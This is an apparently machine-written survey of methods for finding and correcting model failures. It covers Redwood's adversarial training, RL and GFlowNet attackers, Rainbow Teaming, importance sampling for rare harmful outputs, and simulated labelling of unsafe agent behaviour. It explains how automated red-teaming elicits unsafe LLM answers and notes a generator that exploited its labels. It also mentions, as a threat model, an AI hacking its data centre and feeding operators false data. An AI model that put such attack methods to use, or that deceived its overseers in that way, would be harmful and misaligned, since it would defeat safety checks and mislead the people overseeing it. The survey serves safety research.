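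The classifier had not learned even the attacks it was trained on very well. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although people had labelled most of them injurious. Redwood Research attributed this to its models being too small to learn much from about 6,000 injurious attacks. The training could still make attacks take longer, because at a threshold of 0.002, a small rise in a snippet's score can be enough to block it.

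A larger classifier would probably have done better, but Redwood Research thought that using one would teach little about alignment. Its classifier could fail by misunderstanding a sentence, whereas causing the catastrophes that alignment researchers worry about takes skill, and a capable model could avoid them by not acting. Poor choices in the training process could explain the results, so the project did not show that adversarial training fails.

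### Language models that write from examples

GPT-3 could only vary attacks that people had already found, but developers can also ask a language model for new inputs of a given kind. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) describe how they did this at Apple to train a small safety classifier. Experts divided the risks into categories and wrote seed examples for each, including borderline cases. A language model expanded the list of concepts, and a program inserted them into templates that resembled real requests. The results were then rewritten to vary their style and tone.

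Each example's label, safe or unsafe, comes from the prompt used to generate it. The language model may not have followed that prompt, so the team treated the labels as provisional and cleaned the data before using it.

A model that writes from examples tends to produce typical members of a category, which are not necessarily the ones the target model gets wrong. Ilin and colleagues therefore trained their generator on difficult cases. They first trained a classifier with 300 million parameters, measured its loss on every training example, and discarded the 20% with the highest loss as likely outliers. They then fine-tuned a larger model on the remaining examples with above-average loss and used it to write 10,000 new examples for the classifier. The discarded 20% may well have included some genuine errors that the classifier made with confidence.

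On ToxicChat, a public collection of chatbot prompts, training on the new examples raised the classifier's AUPRC from 0.737 to 0.783, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a single threshold, fell from 0.686 to 0.572. The classifier ranked prompts by risk better than before, but it probably needed a new threshold.

### Why a reward for failure collapses

Reinforcement learning can adapt a generator to one particular target. An attacker model writes a prompt x, the target answers it, and a safety classifier returns a reward r(x), the probability that the answer is harmful. The training program then adjusts the attacker so that it writes highly rewarded prompts more often. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, write the usual objective as

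maximise E[r(x)] − β KL(p‖p_ref)

where p is the attacker's distribution over prompts and p_ref is that of an ordinary language model. KL measures how far apart the two distributions are, and β sets how much the difference counts. This second term keeps the prompts readable.

An attacker rewarded only for success can earn more by repeating one kind of attack than by using many. For example, if one kind works against a target 95% of the time and nine others work 90% of the time, an attacker that uses only the first earns an average reward of 0.95. An attacker that divides its attempts equally among all ten earns 0.905, even though the developer would much rather have all ten kinds to train on.

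Collapse can also happen when all ten kinds of prompt work equally well. The attacker is rewarded only for prompts it writes, so the first kind to succeed is tried more often and reinforced again.

The KL term should help. The distribution that maximises the full objective is

p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β)

With β = 0.1, a prompt that works 95% of the time gets about 1.6 times the weight of an equally natural prompt that works 90% of the time, so all ten kinds of attack should still appear. With β = 0.01, the first prompt gets about 148 times the weight, and the other nine kinds nearly disappear. Even with a well-chosen β, training may settle on a few kinds long before it reaches this distribution.

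Ilin and colleagues used a classifier's loss as the reward for their generator. Under two standard algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE, the generator quickly collapsed when the rewards lacked variety. A more constrained algorithm, GRPO, avoided the collapse, but the generator exploited the labels. By reading the output, the team discovered that it produced unsafe text when the label was safe and vice versa, so the classifier's correct answers counted as large errors.

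One remedy is to add a reward for novelty, such as a bonus for prompts whose embeddings are far from those of earlier prompts. Another is to train the attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which aims to sample prompts in proportion to their reward instead of finding the highest one. For a prompt x, its loss is

(log p(x) + log Z − log R(x))², where R(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β)

and Z is a constant that the program learns during training. The loss is zero for every prompt only when p(x) = R(x)/Z, which is the distribution above. The program can also compute this loss on stored prompts, so the attacker is less likely to forget old attacks when it finds new ones.

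The program can compute the loss only on prompts it has, so the loss can be close to zero even if the attacker has never written a certain kind of prompt. Yun and colleagues found that a GFlowNet attacker wrote many versions of a single request for private information. The prompts looked varied when measured by their embeddings, but a safety classifier put them all in the same category of harm. The researchers recommend measuring variety by harm category as well as by embeddings.

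### Retraining the target during the search

Yun and colleagues' method, Active Attacks, pushes an attacker to find different prompts by changing the target. The attacker first searches for successful prompts. At regular intervals, the method has the target write refusals to all the successful prompts collected so far and fine-tunes the target on those refusals, so the prompts stop earning the attacker a reward. The method also resets the attacker to its original state, because an attacker that has specialised in one kind of prompt is slow to try others. The variety of the prompts stopped increasing after about five rounds.

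This is the frequent updating that Redwood's project lacked, with language models in place of contractors. To test it, Yun and colleagues used several methods to collect 1,024 attacks each on four small models released in 2024 and 2025, including versions of Llama and Gemma. They fine-tuned a copy of the target on each collection, then attacked every copy with prompts from all the methods. The reinforcement-learning methods had the same number of attempts. On average, the retrained models withstood these shares of the attacks:

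| Source of the training attacks | Attacks withstood |
|---|---|
| No retraining | 39.6% |
| Language model shown five example attacks | 52.3% |
| Language model fine-tuned on known attacks | 55.8% |
| REINFORCE, rewarded only for failures | 81.5% |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

Writing attacks from examples helped least because it rarely found effective ones. The novelty reward added little. Active Attacks closed most of the gap that the plain GFlowNet left, and retraining the target added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or about 6%, to a run of 22 hours and 34 minutes. Prompts collected from the smallest target also helped protect nine other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. These nine models then withstood 97% to 99% of attacks.

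Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on the plain GFlowNet's prompts, while the plain GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained with Active Attacks. The paper's abstract describes this as an improvement in attack success from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400 times, although the two rates come from attacks on different models. Active Attacks clearly did better, but the ratio is so large mainly because 0.07% is close to zero.

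The 99.7% figure also depends on the classifier used to judge the attacks. Meta's Llama Guard 2 was used both to reward the attackers and to judge which attacks succeeded, so the method may have learned some of the classifier's mistakes. With a different classifier, Active Attacks still beat the plain GFlowNet, but by a smaller margin, with 87% of its prompts succeeding against 82%. The test attacks all came from the methods being compared, not from people trying to defeat the finished model. Scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed, but none of them measures whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests.

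### A grid of attacks

A developer who knows what kinds of variety are needed can specify them in advance. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, made a grid with ten categories of risk along one side, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten styles of attack along the other, such as role play or misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. The search repeats four steps:

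1. Pick a prompt at random from the grid, and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells with weak prompts.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category and style.
3. Discard the rewrite if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Run the target on the rewrite, and have a judge model compare the response with the one produced by the cell's current prompt. The prompt with the more unsafe response keeps the cell.

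This is a form of quality-diversity search, a family of methods from evolutionary computing. Prompts compete only within a cell, so a strong attack in one cell can't displace weaker ones elsewhere, though it can serve as a starting point for another category. The judge's comparison also pushes each cell towards more severe failures, whereas Redwood's instructions pushed contractors towards mild ones.

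After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid produced unsafe responses from small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 (released in 2023 and 2024). When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the wording check in step 3, the success rate rose to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike, which made the collection less useful. Their average overlap in wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused its best prompts in many cells.

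The team then tested the prompts as training data. Fifteen searches against Llama 2 produced 1,500 prompts. A larger Llama 2 model wrote refusals to 1,200 of them, and the team fine-tuned the target model on those prompts and refusals. On the other 300 prompts, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%.

A new search against the retrained model still reached a 39% attack success rate. The 300 held-out prompts came from the same kind of search against the original model, so they mostly tested whether the effect of retraining carried over to similar prompts. The new search could look for failures the first round had missed. A developer who measured only the held-out prompts would have concluded that the problem was almost solved. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds to help but reported only one.

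The number of successes also depends on the judge. On a separate test covering 100 specific harmful behaviours, Llama Guard counted 66 successes among 1,000 generated prompts, while the benchmark's own classifier counted 8. Both ranked Rainbow Teaming above PAIR, an earlier method. Human raters also disagree with each other. In a check of 100 responses, two human raters agreed 83% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time.

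Samvelyan (2024) writes in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that Rainbow Teaming helped evaluate and improve the safety of Llama 3, which Meta built into WhatsApp and Messenger.

A grid guarantees variety only along the axes its designers chose. For example, a grid of risks and styles won't direct the search toward very long conversations, even if the model fails in them.

### Searching for whole regions of failure

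In *ATLAS-AL*, Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026) try to map all the inputs on which a model fails, instead of collecting separate examples. They give each input a score that is positive when the model fails and negative when it does not. After testing some inputs, their program fits a statistical model that predicts the score μ(x) of any other input, with uncertainty σ(x). The program corrects the statistical model's errors using test results it set aside, then uses the corrected predictions to choose which inputs to test next.

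Half of the search looks for the edges of failure regions, where this score is highest:

a(x) = cβσ(x) − |μ(x)|

Here c and β are weights. The first term favours areas the search has hardly explored, and the second is uncertainty sampling again. The other half of the search favours inputs that probably lie inside a failure region.

Experiments on artificial functions show why the program needs to search both near the edges of failure regions and in their interiors. In one experiment with 100 input variables, 5% of all inputs counted as failures. When the program searched only near the edges, its map covered 16% of the failure region, but only 1.5% of its tests found failures. When it searched only the interiors, 91% of its tests found failures, but the map covered less than 1% of the region. When it split its tests evenly between the two, 50% found failures, though the map still covered only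 19% of the region.

Gibson and colleagues also tested image classifiers. They used a program that generates realistic pictures of a chosen class, and searched for settings that produced pictures the classifier would assign to a particular wrong class. With 650 tests, their method found an average of 115 failures in an ImageNet classifier that had already undergone adversarial training. A rival method, SignHunter, found 195, but these were bunched much more tightly.

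Seeing many failures from the same region can help a developer diagnose the cause. In one case, the classifier labelled pictures of stingrays as great white sharks, and all the pictures showed open ocean. The classifier had probably learned to associate open ocean with sharks, which would be hard to guess from a single picture. However, the method relies on the image generator for the true label, so a picture that no longer looked like a stingray would also count as a failure.

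The artificial tests also made failures easier to find, since their failure rate of 5% is 500 times as high as 1 in 10,000. The program chose 112 of its 650 inputs at random, and at 5% about six of those would be failures. At 1 in 10,000, there would be a 99% chance of finding none, and the search would depend on near-failures scoring visibly higher than ordinary inputs. Gibson and colleagues leave retraining on the results to future work, so their experiments don't show whether an evenly spread set of failures corrects a model better than a larger, more repetitive one.

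## Should the most informative input or the most dangerous failure come first?

A developer who finds more possible failures than people can label or correct has to decide which to deal with first. The "most useful" input depends on four separate quantities:

- label uncertainty, which is how hard it is to predict whether the output will be a failure;
- failure probability, which is how likely the output is to be a failure;
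- severity, which is how much harm the failure would do in use;
- frequency, which is how often people send inputs of this kind.

The base rate of a failure is how often a type of prompt occurs multiplied by how often the model fails on it. If one prompt in 100,000 asks for a poison recipe and the model complies 2% of the time, the base rate is 1 in 5 million prompts.

### Three prompts in opposite orders

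Suppose a chatbot's developer can label only one more prompt and has three candidates. Prompt A asks for a joke, which may or may not be rude. Prompt B asks for an insult, which the chatbot nearly always provides. Prompt C asks for a poison recipe, which the chatbot nearly always refuses to give. The developer gives a rude answer a severity of 1 and a poison recipe a severity of 1,000.

| Prompt | Failure probability | Severity | Entropy (bits) | Expected harm |
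|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.95 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.02 | 1,000 | 0.14 | 20 |

Entropy measures uncertainty about the label. It is calculated here with base-2 logarithms, so an even chance scores 1. Entropy ranks the prompts in the order A, B, C. Expected harm, which is the probability of failure times its severity, reverses that order to C, B, A.

Frequency can change the order again. If users send prompts like A 1,000 times a day, prompts like B 100 times a day and prompts like C once every ten days, the expected harm per day is 500, 95 and 2. A ranks first again, this time because of its frequency rather than its label uncertainty. But past frequency is a poor guide when people choose inputs to cause harm. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) warns that rare inputs can become much more common when an adversary picks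 them. If a wording that gets the recipe spreads online and people send it 100 times a day, C's expected harm rises to 2,000 a day.

### How far to trust the expected-harm ranking

C ranks first on expected harm per prompt because of its severity score of 1,000. That score is a guess, but C would stay ahead of B at any severity above 47.5.

The failure probability may be less reliable. Suppose the developer sampled 50 answers to prompt C, found one recipe, and so estimated the probability as 0.02. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.106, so C's expected harm could be anywhere from 0.5, the same as A's, to 106. If the true probability is 0.02, a sample of 50 answers has a 36% chance of containing no recipe, in which case the developer would estimate the expected harm as zero.

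Real models have a small probability of failing on many inputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it chose the most likely token at every step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

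The probability also depends on the wording. Phi-4, another 2024 model, had an estimated 1 in a million chance, roughly, of answering a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Among 25 ordinary rewordings of the question, the highest estimate was 19%. Taking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the typical effect of rewording, but a developer who measured only the original wording would have ranked the request far too low.

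Severity is even harder to measure, because no experiment can establish how many rude jokes are as bad as one poison recipe. Automatic judges usually use a short scale or a threshold, which avoids the question. The judge that Angell and colleagues used for these requests gives one of five scores from 0 to 1, so its worst score is only four times its mildest non-zero score. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) counts the answers that a language model rates as seriously harmful. One of the models in the paper justified a harmful answer by reasoning that a shiv was "just a small weapon". This kind of count can show whether harmful answers become more common, but it gives instructions for a shiv the same weight as instructions for something far deadlier.

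A developer who doesn't trust a single severity scale can reserve part of the labelling budget for catastrophic failures and rank the remaining inputs separately. Ziegler and colleagues similarly kept catastrophes separate from ordinary performance. The whole ranking then no longer depends on one doubtful number, though the developer still has to choose how to divide the budget.

### What a label can correct

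Labeling borderline inputs establishes the boundary between acceptable responses and failures. If people decide that the joke in prompt A is rude, the model learns something about many similar jokes. Their disagreements can also expose a gap in the written requirement, which the developer can fix before paying for thousands more labels. Borderline inputs also produce failures quickly. Fifty labels on prompts like A yield about 25 failures, compared with about one for prompts like C.

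That one failure may still matter more than the other 25 together. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested five agents against 432 versions of an attack. Ranking by mean or median score put an agent with catastrophic failures first, ahead of one that had none. When rare failures are unacceptable, the paper recommends judging agents mainly on the strongest attacks, but it notes that judging only by the worst case can be too conservative elsewhere.

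However, training on a dangerous prompt may achieve little if the model already handles it well. If the chatbot refuses prompt C 98% of the time, training on a refusal gives a loss of only about −ln 0.98 = 0.02. To correct the other 2%, the developer needs the recipes as examples of what to avoid, and has to sample about 50 answers to get one. Multiplying the loss by severity strengthens the correction, but one mislabelled example can then count as much as 1,000 correctly labelled ones.

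Another option is to train a second model to produce the bad answers. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), the second model learned to find outputs that a toxicity classifier rated toxic, while the main model moved towards neutral ones. The main model also began producing repetitive phrases such as "member member", because the experiment didn't reward fluent text.

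### Does training on mild failures prevent severe ones?

If correcting mild failures also prevented severe ones, developers could mostly label borderline inputs and avoid estimating severity. This would work if failures differed only in degree, because a model that learned the cut-off from borderline inputs would also get everything beyond it right.

After training on mostly borderline attacks, Redwood Research's injury classifier still missed a plain description of a violent death. Redwood found this unsurprising, since the training set had no failures like that one, and recommended training on the most egregious failures.

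This is a reason not to assume that the protection carries over, but it doesn't test the claim. The classifier had barely learned its borderline examples, so nobody knows how it would have behaved if it had learned them well. Redwood also had no classifier trained on severe failures for comparison, and it left open how far training on weaker attacks protects against stronger ones. To test the claim directly, researchers could train one model on mild failures and another on the same number of severe ones, then search both for severe failures.

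The answer probably depends on how the failures are related. Learning to avoid mild threats may well help a model avoid death threats. It is much less likely to help with the catastrophes that worry Redwood most, such as an AI system hacking into the data centre it runs in and feeding its operators false data, because a sentence that hints at an injury isn't a milder version of such an attack.

### Searching directly for catastrophes

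A developer can instead define a catastrophe and search for inputs that cause it, but a program can't learn to predict an event that almost never happens. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind dealt with this by learning from weaker versions of the same system. They tested agents in two simulations. In one, the agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes (runs of the simulation). It had trained for about 300,000 episodes, so even repeating all of its training would have produced only two or three falls to learn from.

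But earlier versions of the agent had fallen often, and the training records showed when. The search worked as follows:

1. For each training episode, record the starting situation, how far training had progressed and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting situation and the stage of training.
3. Draw many starting situations at random, and run the finished agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability.
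4. Repeat with new situations until the agent fails.

The search can work even when the predicted probabilities are far too high, as long as they rank the situations in roughly the right order. It typically found a humanoid failure after 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing needed, and a car failure after 5 episodes, about 198 times fewer. Including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor, the humanoid search was about 61 times as fast as random testing.

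A simpler method replayed the situations in which the agent had failed during training. It often beat random testing, but for one humanoid agent it found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those situations without becoming safe in others.

A search that concentrates on difficult situations produces far more failures than ordinary use, so the raw failure count can't serve as an estimate of the true rate. Importance weights correct for this. Let u(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary use and v(x) its probability in the tests. Each failure then counts as u(x)/v(x) of a failure, and the estimated rate from n tests is

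(1/n) Σ c(xᵢ) u(xᵢ)/v(xᵢ)

where c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1% of situations are hard and cause a failure once in 100 tries, while the other 99% are easy and cause one once in a million. The true rate is about 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 random tests would find about one failure. If half of the tests use hard situations, 10,000 tests find about 50. Hard situations are 1% of ordinary use and 50% of the tests, so each failure counts as 0.02. The estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 1 in 10,000 again.

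The even split in this example comes from the rule that Uesato and colleagues derived. With a perfect predictor f(x), the estimate varies least when

v(x) ∝ u(x) √f(x)

A hard situation is 10,000 times as likely to cause a failure as an easy one, so the rule tests it 100 times as often, relative to how often it comes up in ordinary use. Easy situations are about 99 times as common, so each kind gets about half of the tests.

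Even with an imperfect predictor, the estimate is correct on average if the predictor never assigns zero probability to a situation that can cause a failure. But if the predictor badly underrates some kind of failure, the estimate from any one set of tests will probably be too low. Failures of that kind will rarely appear in the tests, and the few that do will carry very large weights.

Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes with the guided method and 510,000 with random testing. This 34-fold reduction is much smaller than the reduction for finding one failure, because a good estimate has to cover every important kind of failure. In another test, the goal was to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. Random testing found no failures for 36 of them, so it could not rank those. The guided method picked an agent more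 than three times as reliable.

The method considers failure probability when choosing tests and frequency when applying the weights. It accounts for severity only in its definition of a catastrophe, so a collision with a wall counts the same at any speed. It also assumes that weaker agents fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. If training removes the old weaknesses and introduces a new one, the method may test the wrong inputs.

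### From simulated agents to language models

Later researchers extended both the search and the estimation. *CoachNet* (2021) trained its failure predictor on weaker agents too, but used it to choose which episodes an agent learned from. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) trained an adversary to find rare events that build up over a sequence of actions, and left training agents on those events to future work. The weights are harder to compute for sequences because, as *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) explains, a tester often cannot calculate how probable a whole sequence was.

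In language models, this calculation is easier, because the model assigns a probability to every token it writes. Angell and colleagues used this to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to a particular prompt. In place of a weaker agent, they made an unsafe version of the model. They took the difference between its average internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and added it to the activations while the model was writing. They sampled answers from this unsafe version and gave each harmful one the weight

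(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

To keep the weights from becoming extreme, the method blended the two models' predictions and could switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

A developer could use this method to get a much better estimate for prompt C than one recipe in 50 answers gives. The method requires access to the model's parameters and a judge to recognise harmful answers, so the judge's mistakes would affect the estimate. The severity of 1,000 would still be a guess.

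*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* applied importance sampling to the inputs of small language models. It notes that using this method to find inputs and then training on them to reduce rare outputs amounts to ordinary adversarial training.

### Using uncertainty to guide generation

Active learning usually chooses inputs from an existing pool, but it can also choose the starting points for new ones. Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, used it to train classifiers that recognise messages about self-harm, emergencies and medical, legal or financial problems. They grouped about 11,000 unlabelled Reddit posts into clusters. In each of five rounds, they picked the posts in each cluster with the highest entropy under the current classifier, 20 posts in all. A person labelled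 each post, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote five variations of it meant to keep the same label. They ended each round by retraining the classifier.

Each selection method ended up with 600 training examples, to which the team added 150 labelled posts from the start. The best classifier, a version of RoBERTa (a small language model from 2019), had these average F1 scores across the six classes:

| How posts were selected | Emergency examples | F1 |
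|---|---|---|
| At random | 12 | 66.0 |
| A representative subset | 0 | 66.3 |
| Highest entropy overall | 24 | 68.2 |
| Highest entropy in each cluster | 30 | 71.5 |

Without the generated variations, the best score was 64.3, so generation and selection both seem to have helped. The gain in emergency examples is less impressive than it looks because each selected post became six examples. The 30 emergency examples came from about five posts, and the 12 in the random set came from two.

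The method found more emergencies because it spread its choices across clusters, not because emergencies are dangerous. The F1 score gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, but a missed suicide threat counts no more than a missed question about a loan.

### Learning which failures to train on

Developers can use uncertainty and severity to guess what training on an input will achieve. They could instead train on some failures, measure the result and adjust the next selection. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning What to Fail On* with a contextual bandit, a program that chooses between options based on a description of each and learns from the resulting reward.

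They tested it on natural language inference, in which a model reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If the first statement is "A man is asleep on a train", for example, "A man is driving a car" contradicts it. The target was a version of RoBERTa with 125 million parameters, already trained on a collection called SNLI. Each round has these steps:

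1. Retrieve training examples similar to a given statement, with equal numbers for each answer, and have Llama 4 Scout write a new second statement that should lead to a chosen answer.
2. Run the target on each new pair and keep only the pairs it gets wrong.
3. Have three other language models (Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Qwen3) judge each remaining pair, and keep it only if all three agree with the intended answer.
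4. Convert the remaining failures into embeddings and group them into clusters, which might correspond to errors about negation or numbers.
5. Have the bandit choose clusters to train on, using statistics such as their size, average loss, average entropy, difference from earlier choices and past rewards.
6. Retrain the target on a mixture of the selected failures and its original data, then measure how it changed.

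The judges in step 3 tend to remove pairs whose correct answer is unclear, leaving clear cases that the target gets wrong. The method therefore makes little use of inputs like prompt A. Strict judging also seems to improve accuracy. In a separate comparison on SNLI, training on the 16,147 pairs approved by a single judge gave 91.02% accuracy, while training on the 6,438 approved by all three gave 92.13%.

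After each round, the bandit receives the reward

G = (gain in robustness) − β₁ (forgetting) − β₂ (cost)

The gain in robustness is the improvement on a validation set of difficult examples, forgetting is any loss of performance on ordinary examples, and β₁ and β₂ weight the penalties. Cost is the share of the round's training budget that the selected failures use. The method divides the whole budget among the chosen clusters in proportion to their size, so the cost is nearly the same whichever clusters it chooses, unless they contain too few failures to fill the budget. Every chosen cluster also receives the same reward, so a useless cluster can be rewarded for the improvement produced by a useful one chosen alongside it.

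Kazoom and colleagues report accuracy on SNLI and two harder collections, ANLI and MultiNLI, with parts of the method removed or replaced:

| Version | SNLI | ANLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target before retraining | 88.48% | 75.04% | 54.67% |
| Full method | 92.60% | 80.95% | 71.99% |
| Clusters chosen at random | 89.70% | 76.50% | 66.20% |
| Clusters with the lowest confidence | 90.84% | 78.12% | 69.21% |
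| Clusters with the highest loss | 91.02% | 78.45% | 69.68% |
| Failures chosen individually, without clusters | 90.85% | 78.20% | 69.10% |
| No judges | 91.68% | 78.91% | 70.02% |
| Pairs the target gets right also kept | 89.15% | 76.90% | 66.50% |
| No original data in the mixture | 90.54% | 79.12% | 69.21% |

On SNLI, a bandit that stopped learning after the first round reached 91.20%, while an impractical version that retrained the target separately on every cluster before choosing reached 93.40%.

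The team's earlier paper casts doubt on the reported gain of 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points from learning which clusters to choose rather than picking those with the highest loss. *VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline with the same retrieval, generation and judging but no clusters and no bandit. Its best accuracies were 92.60%, 80.95% and 71.99%, the same as the new paper's. The two papers' results without judges and without original data also match to the last digit.

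The headline gains therefore can't be credited to the bandit. They also conflict with the new paper's comparisons, in which removing the clusters lowers SNLI accuracy to 90.85%, although the old pipeline reached 92.60% without clusters. The tables don't show how much accuracy varies between runs. Another table tests different values of a selection threshold, which the method supposedly doesn't use. Generating, filtering and judging new pairs seems to have helped the target, but it's unclear whether learning which clusters to choose adds anything.

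Neither the reward nor the statistics that the bandit uses to choose clusters include severity. This matters little for natural language inference, where one wrong answer is usually about as bad as another. In a safety classifier, it could direct training away from the worst failures. Suppose a validation set has 1,000 examples, one of which is catastrophic. Correcting that one raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while correcting 20 mild failures raises it by 2 points, so the bandit learns to select the mild ones. Small clusters also get fewer training examples, even if their failures are severe.

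A developer could weight the validation examples by severity instead. If the catastrophic example had a weight of 1,000 and the others had a weight of 1 each, correcting it would raise the weighted score by about 50 points, and correcting the 20 mild failures would raise it by 1. But almost all of the reward would depend on the target's answer to a single example. To make the reward reliable, the developer would need many different catastrophic validation examples, in addition to those used for training.

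## Can exposing a failure cause harm itself?

Unlike a classifier that misses an injury in a test story, an agent can do damage while its developers are still looking for its failures, because it takes actions such as steering a robot or running commands on a computer. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns to avoid an accident by having it and losing reward. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, trained such an agent to collect apples on a simulated platform with open edges. Even in the best case, it fell off more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. Few owners of a real robot could accept that many falls. Waiting for failures to appear in the logs of ordinary use is no safer, because by then they have already harmed a user.

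### Labelling behaviour that never happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed asking people about accidents that exist only in a simulation. Their method, ReQueST, trains a reward model, which predicts how a person would rate each step of an agent's behaviour. The agent starts acting only once the reward model is ready:

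1. Record what happens in the environment under many different actions, and train a simulator on the recordings.
2. Use the simulator to compose a trajectory (a sequence of situations and actions) that would be useful to label.
3. Ask a person to mark each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain the reward model, which averages the predictions of four networks, and return to step 2 until the person is satisfied with it.
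5. Run the agent, which simulates possible actions and chooses those with the highest predicted reward.

In step 2, the program searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is an acquisition score, p(τ) is the trajectory's probability according to the simulator, and λ sets how much realism counts. The program composes separate trajectories for four versions of J:

- High reward: J is the total predicted reward. The person sees what the reward model rates as good and can correct its mistakes, which an agent would otherwise learn to exploit.
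- Low reward: J is minus that total. This adds examples of unsafe behaviour, which recordings may hardly contain, and shows the person whether the model recognises danger.
- Uncertainty: J is the disagreement among the four networks. It works out to the same expected information gain that developers use to rank a pool, averaged over the steps.
- Novelty: J is the average distance from trajectories that already have labels. This helps early on, when disagreement is a poor guide.

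Every unsafe step carries the same penalty, so none of these scores ranks accidents by severity.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method with a program in place of the person. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started near the goal during training and near the trap in the final test. At first, the reward model had seen only a few routes to the goal, and it wrongly predicted a high reward for going past the goal towards the far corner. The high-reward trajectories led to that corner, and the labels corrected the mistake. The finished model recognised every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Two rival methods could collect labels only for places the agent had visited in training. They found no unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

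Much of this advantage came from the simulator. Reddy and colleagues wrote it by hand for this task, and it let ReQueST query any point on the map, including points the agent could not have reached in one step. When they let a rival method query random points anywhere on the map, ReQueST's remaining advantage was that it learned faster.

The acquisition scores mattered more in a car-racing game, where the agent saw only images and the simulator was a trained network. ReQueST clearly beat random sampling from the simulator in this game. Removing the low-reward trajectories hurt performance most, because the car rarely left the road unless the program searched for trajectories that made it do so. The program did best when it followed the simulator's predictions strictly, whereas on the map it had to ignore realism to find the trap.

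When test conditions matched training conditions, ReQueST's results were mixed. It beat the other methods in the car-racing game, but on the map and in a test with handwritten digits it did no better than they did, and sometimes worse. ReQueST also needs recordings to build its simulator. In these experiments the recordings came mostly from random actions, which could themselves cause accidents. Reddy and colleagues suggested using recordings of people behaving safely instead.

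### The test in three dimensions

Rahtz and colleagues tried this on their apple-collecting task. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the platform while trying not to fall off, and the team trained a simulator on the resulting 15,000 recordings. One more contractor then spent ten hours rating 700 simulated clips, drawing curves to show how the reward should rise and fall rather than choosing one of three labels. The first 500 clips showed random actions, and the other 200 showed behavior that the reward model scored very high or very low.

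The method caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning. All of these falls were contractors' mistakes. When the team removed the recordings of falls and repeated the process, the agent was about as safe as before, so it had not needed to see real accidents. But it ate only two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three.

In another version, the distance between two blocks determined the agent's reward, and touching the blocks counted as unsafe. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level, and it barely attempted the task. Only the agent produced by ReQueST could do the task.

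Rahtz and colleagues point out that people can show a simulator what danger looks like only if there are visible warning signs before the accident. When a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, there is no stage between a secure grip and a broken cup that a safe recording could show. People must also be able to recognise danger, and they might not notice if a future system tampers with its reward. Labels also depend on the simulation's accuracy. A person may correctly approve a clip that shows a robot stopping in time, although the real robot would not have stopped.

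### When agents under test reached real systems

Agents built on language models now browse the web and run commands. A developer who wants to know whether an agent can break into computers has to let it try. Developers run these tests in isolated computing environments called sandboxes. They often switch off some safeguards too, because blocking the agent would hide what it can do.

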